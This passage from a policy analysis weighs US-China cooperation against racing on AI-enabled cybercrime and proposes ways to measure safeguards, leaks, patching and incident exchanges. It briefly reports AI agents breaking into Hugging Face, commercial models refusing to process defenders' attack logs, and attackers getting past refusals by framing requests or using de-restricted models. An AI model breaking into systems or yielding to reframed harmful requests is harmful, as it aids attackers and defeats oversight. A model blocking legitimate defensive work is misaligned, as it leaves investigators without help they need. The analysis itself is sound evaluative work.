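*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a fuller model of a related choice. A developer can keep a dangerous model behind its own service, give defenders a head start before publishing the weights, or publish immediately with or without safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumed inputs, immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of cases, a head start in 31.3%, permanent restriction in 18.3%, and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%.

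These percentages aren't probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. Permanent restriction was best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. A more elaborate model therefore can't settle the argument until someone measures the inputs.

### Adding a small chance of catastrophe

Suppose there is also a one in 1,000 chance each year that a non-state actor causes a catastrophe, with a harm of 100,000 on the same invented scale. The expected harm from this is 100 a year. If the agreement covers and blocks the same shares as before, it prevents another 12 of that harm, and the net benefit rises from 2 to 14.

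But an agreement could also make war more likely, if leaked knowledge or a smaller lead tempted one side to attack. If a war did as much harm as the catastrophe, raising the yearly chance of war by about one in 7,000 would cancel the whole benefit. The agreement might instead make war less likely, by helping officials recognise when an attack is the work of criminals. No study could detect a change that small in either direction, so people who care mainly about catastrophes will have to rely on judgement for longer than those who care mainly about fraud and hacking.

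### Why the absence of disaster proves little

In this example, the agreement lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe caused by a non-state actor from 0.1% to 0.088%. The chance of going ten years without one is 99.0% with no agreement and 99.1% with it. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence for either policy, and a single catastrophe wouldn't settle the question either.

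Smaller successes are also hard to see. If someone asks a model how to grow a pathogen, is refused and gives up, the exchange leaves at most a line in a company's records. Nobody can tell whether the person would have tried to grow it, would have failed in the laboratory, or had a harmless reason for asking, such as research for a novel. Supporters of a US lead have the same difficulty showing successes, because if a hospital fixes a security flaw before criminals find it, there is no attack to report.

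Even the number of banned users doesn't show how many attacks were prevented. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking activity. Some of those users probably switched to another model, and others might have failed without the ban.

### Which models do attackers use?

There are few records for calculating the covered share, although it should be the easiest input to measure. Mai (2026) notes in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* that incident reports rarely specify which AI models criminals used or how well existing defences worked.

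AI companies know the most about their own customers. In Anthropic's sample of banned accounts from March 2025 to March 2026, the share that the company rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain part of the increase. They also chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the sample may not represent all banned accounts. Google has published cases of hackers using its Gemini models, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. But neither company can see what share of all attackers uses its models.

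The use of open-weight models is harder to observe. *OllamaDrama* (2026) describes a decoy that imitates an unprotected AI server and records what intruders do with it. Some intruders downloaded models that had been modified not to refuse requests, and others hid malicious code in model files. The method captures real behaviour, but it misses anyone who runs a model such as GLM-5.3 on their own computer.

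Seized computers would be a better source. The FBI and China's Ministry of Public Security could each examine a random sample of computers from closed hacking and fraud cases, record which AI models they found, and publish the totals without names. Careless criminals would be overrepresented because they get caught more often, but the totals would give a first estimate of the covered share, which has to exceed 50% in the example for the agreement to be worthwhile.

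### How much would common safeguards block?

The two countries have no common guideline on safeguards, so no one can yet compare models from before and after one. If they adopt one, government testers such as CAISI and their Chinese counterparts could run the same hidden questions on the same companies' models before it takes effect and a year later. They should also test models the guideline doesn't cover, since safeguards might improve without it.

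Suppose 60 of 100 harmful test requests get through at first. A year later, 20 get through on models the guideline covers and 50 on similar models it doesn't cover. The guideline then seems to have stopped 30 of the 50 requests that would otherwise have succeeded, or 60%. If two-thirds of the people it stops find another way, the share blocked falls to 20%.

The number of people who find another way is the hardest part to estimate. Mai found that safeguards significantly affected how much useful criminal information models gave. But TechTarget reports that less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions that Verizon and Anthropic studied involved uncommon techniques, so many attackers could probably continue with older tools.

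Tests can also overstate protection when real attackers phrase their requests better than testers do. Lawfare describes a hacker who met very little resistance from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 once he framed his requests suitably. It adds that he could now get the same automation by running Qwen 3.6 on a local machine. Companies could measure some of the switching between their models by agreeing to look for the same server addresses after one of them bans a user.

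The tests should also count the defenders whom safeguards block. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, it first tried commercial models, which refused to process the real attack commands in its records. The company finished the work by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, as Commey recounts. If a guideline stopped criminals but delayed such investigations, its block rate would overstate its benefit.

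### How much would states learn?

There is even less evidence on leaks. State-affiliated Chinese hackers more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI, including DeepSeek's models, according to the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5, cited in NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. That suggests harm from states may be growing, although a count of attacks doesn't measure harm. The hackers used openly available models, so the increase doesn't show what they would learn from safety talks.

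Harm by states may also become harder to distinguish from harm by non-state actors. Investigators often identify a hacking group by its software. In *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, Uren (2026) describes a Chinese espionage group that uses AI to expand its collection of malware, and expects this to make it much harder to tell which attacks share a culprit.

Before sharing a document, governments could test how much it would help an attacker. They would give it to a randomly chosen half of a group of skilled hackers, then set the whole group the same simulated attack. If the hackers with the document did no better, sharing it would probably give away little. If they got much further, officials could remove the most useful parts and repeat the test. The NSA could run this test for American documents and a Chinese agency for Chinese ones. A test with few hackers might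 miss a modest effect, and a real intelligence service could combine the document with information the hackers lack.

### Do defenders use the time?

Commey also gives a formula for the chance that a defender puts protection in place before attackers get a similar model:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Here μ is the defender's speed, λ is the speed at which attackers find their own route to such a model, and τ is the time in years until anyone can download one. In the main example, Commey assumes that μ is 2.5 and λ is 0.95. With these values, a defender needs about five months on average, and attackers need about 13 months to find their own route.

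| Time until public release | Chance the defender is ready first |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 42% |
| 4 months | 50% |
| 7 months | 63% |
| 8 months | 65% |

Giving up one month of a four-month head start means losing about eight percentage points, compared with about two for an eight-month head start. If defenders are this quick, supporters of a US lead therefore have more reason to protect each month of it in hacking, where the lead is short.

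To find out, researchers need four dates for each flaw: when someone found it, when the software's maintainer heard about it, when a fix came out and when users installed it. Anthropic's public list is the obvious place to start, but Garrity points out that its dates can mislead because the company had updated it only twice by early September, both times in bulk. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 flaws as fixed when the list showed 202. Maintainers had fixed 18 of the listed flaws before Anthropic reported them, so those fixes shouldn't count as a benefit of the programme.

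By convention, researchers wait to disclose a flaw until 90 days after they find it, or about 45 days after a fix if that comes sooner, according to Anthropic. Public records of flaws would therefore still be missing much of the evidence for judging a four-month lead when that lead ended.

The last step, installation, seems to be getting slower. Verizon found that the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43 in 2025, and that organisations fully patched only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of flaws known to be under attack, down from 38% (SecurityWeek). The security company Rapid7 (2026) found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on that list fell from 8.5 days to 5.0. These figures predate Mythos, so they are a baseline for judging whether the American lead has helped since.

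In July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to check flaws found with AI and send them to the people who can fix them. Gold Eagle could record all four dates, but the announcement included no repair times or estimates of harm prevented.

### A trial exchange of incident reports

Existing incident records seldom track a case to its outcome. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, compiles its AI incident monitor from news stories. The AI-generated summary in its entry *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026) attributes the doubling of attacks to "state-affiliated and independent hackers", but NDTV's report attributes it to state-affiliated groups. A researcher who relied on the summary could count some state harm as non-state harm.

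A useful report would include the model's name, what the attacker asked for, how the safeguards responded, what the victim lost, and what the report's recipient did about it. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents among its research priorities, and its contributors include staff of the US companies Anthropic and OpenAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Huawei.

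The two countries could try an exchange for six months with 60 reports of suspicious servers and malicious code. They would send 30 of these immediately, chosen at random, and hold the other 30 for a month. Any report involving a threat to life would go at once and stay outside the trial. Before starting, the two sides would fix and publish their measures of success, for example:

- The recipient answers at least 90% of the reports within a day.
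- Companies close matching accounts in at least twice as many of the immediate cases as of the delayed ones during the first month.
- Staff who check the closures find that fewer than 5% hit innocent users.
- Nobody touches the decoy server addresses that each side has planted in its reports.

The decoys would test for leaks. Each decoy server's address would appear in only one report, so an attempt to break into that server would suggest that someone had passed on the report. Companies close many accounts without foreign help, and the randomly delayed cases would show how many.

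*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* lists speed, expertise, protocols and resilience as the gaps a new channel should fill. A trial could measure the first three fairly well, but it could measure resilience only if a serious dispute broke out during those six months. Both governments might also behave unusually well because they knew they were being measured, or submit only easy cases.

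The trial could be run through unofficial talks if the governments weren't ready. Sarah Beran, a former White House official, told KPBS in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that American officials had used such talks to try out ideas for resuming military contacts before negotiating them formally. AI companies would have to take part too. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to test models, set thresholds and authorise action, support from leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". The trial should therefore count the actions recipients take rather than the messages they exchange.

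### Crisis exercises

American organisations have already run AI crisis exercises. In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran a war game for members and staff of two House committees, simulating a Taiwan crisis with AI-backed Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure (Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026)). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation the institute held for specialists in April 2025. Such exercises can reveal gaps in a plan, but neither seems to have compared teams that had a channel to Beijing with teams that didn't, so they can't show whether a channel helps.

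A comparison would need many teams facing the same simulated attack. Organisers could give a third of them a working channel to Beijing, a third a channel that nobody answers, and a third none. In half the games the attacker would be a criminal gang, and in the other half the Chinese government. The organisers would record how often each team identified the culprit and how often it retaliated against a government that had done nothing. The unanswered channel matters because silence might lead players to blame Beijing more than they would with no channel.

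The players should be people, preferably Chinese as well as American. AI models would cost less, but *Human vs. Machine* (2024) found that experts and language models behaved differently in a simulated US–China crisis. Even experienced officials may take risks in a game that they would avoid in a real crisis, so the difference in retaliations between the groups would be more informative than the total.

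### Attacks before and after an open release

Comparing attacks before and after the release of a strong open-weight model could help show how much downloadable models add to crime. A jump soon after the release would suggest harm, although several things can distort the comparison.

Attacks may already have been rising before Mythos or GLM-5.3 existed. Rapid7 counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws under attack in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. Models are also released so close together that their effects are hard to separate. BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* reports that criminals' discussion of ways around AI restrictions surged from December 2025 to January 2026. It attributes the surge to three closed models released in November, and to DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2, released in December, so DeepSeek-V3.2, the only open model of the five, can't be singled out as the cause. The report also measured what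 criminals discussed, not what they did. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which studied how financial markets respond to new models, also had trouble separating releases because many of its 15-day windows overlapped.

Some before-and-after comparisons are too imprecise to show whether a policy worked. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (2026) evaluated warnings shown to people looking for child sexual abuse material on the dark web. When the campaign began, the odds that a user triggered a warning changed by a factor of 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.13), so the campaign could have reduced those odds by a quarter, raised them slightly or had no effect. Comparing the messages with one another was more informative, and showed that the wording affected how many people sought help.

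Researchers could estimate the effect of GLM-5.3's release by comparing attacks that need its particular abilities with attacks that don't. In a hypothetical example, attacks through newly found browser flaws rise from 100 to 150 in the three months after the release, while break-ins through stolen passwords rise from 1,000 to 1,200. If browser attacks had grown at the same 20% rate, there would have been 120, so the release might explain the other 30. Security companies and insurers have the data to try this. They would still need to check that no other model with similar abilities came out at the same time, and that defenders hadn't become better at spotting browser attacks.

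### Findings that should change minds

| Measurement | Should move supporters of cooperation towards racing | Should move supporters of racing towards cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Models in seized computers | Few are models an agreement could cover | Most are models the two governments could regulate |
| Safeguard tests after a guideline | Chinese models block no more than before, or nearly all attackers switch | Models in both countries block more, and many attackers give up |
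| Leak tests | Shared documents make skilled hackers much more effective | Hackers gain little or nothing |
| Repair dates | A longer lead means many more installed fixes before similar models spread | Most fixes arrive too late, even when the lead grows |
| Trial exchange | Reports go unanswered or decoys attract intruders | Prompt reports lead to more closures, and decoys stay untouched |

The repair dates and the leak tests would be the most useful evidence, because each tests an advantage that one side now largely assumes. If hospitals patched no more flaws during an eight-month lead than during a four-month one, supporters of racing should put much less value on extra months. If even a carefully edited document made hackers much more dangerous, supporters of cooperation should change their position, at least on sharing test methods, though the case for a channel used only to report incidents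 would still hold.

A jump in attacks after a Chinese open-weight release would be harder to interpret because both sides would cite it as evidence. Supporters of chip controls would say that slowing Chinese AI would have delayed the release, while supporters of cooperation would say that a joint limit would have prevented it. Judging between them would require knowing how many months of delay the controls had caused and whether Beijing would accept such a limit.

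Evidence against one policy may not support the other. If attackers mostly use models they downloaded long ago, a new agreement would block little, and a longer American lead wouldn't take those models away. Patching software faster and screening DNA orders would then deserve more money and attention than either policy.
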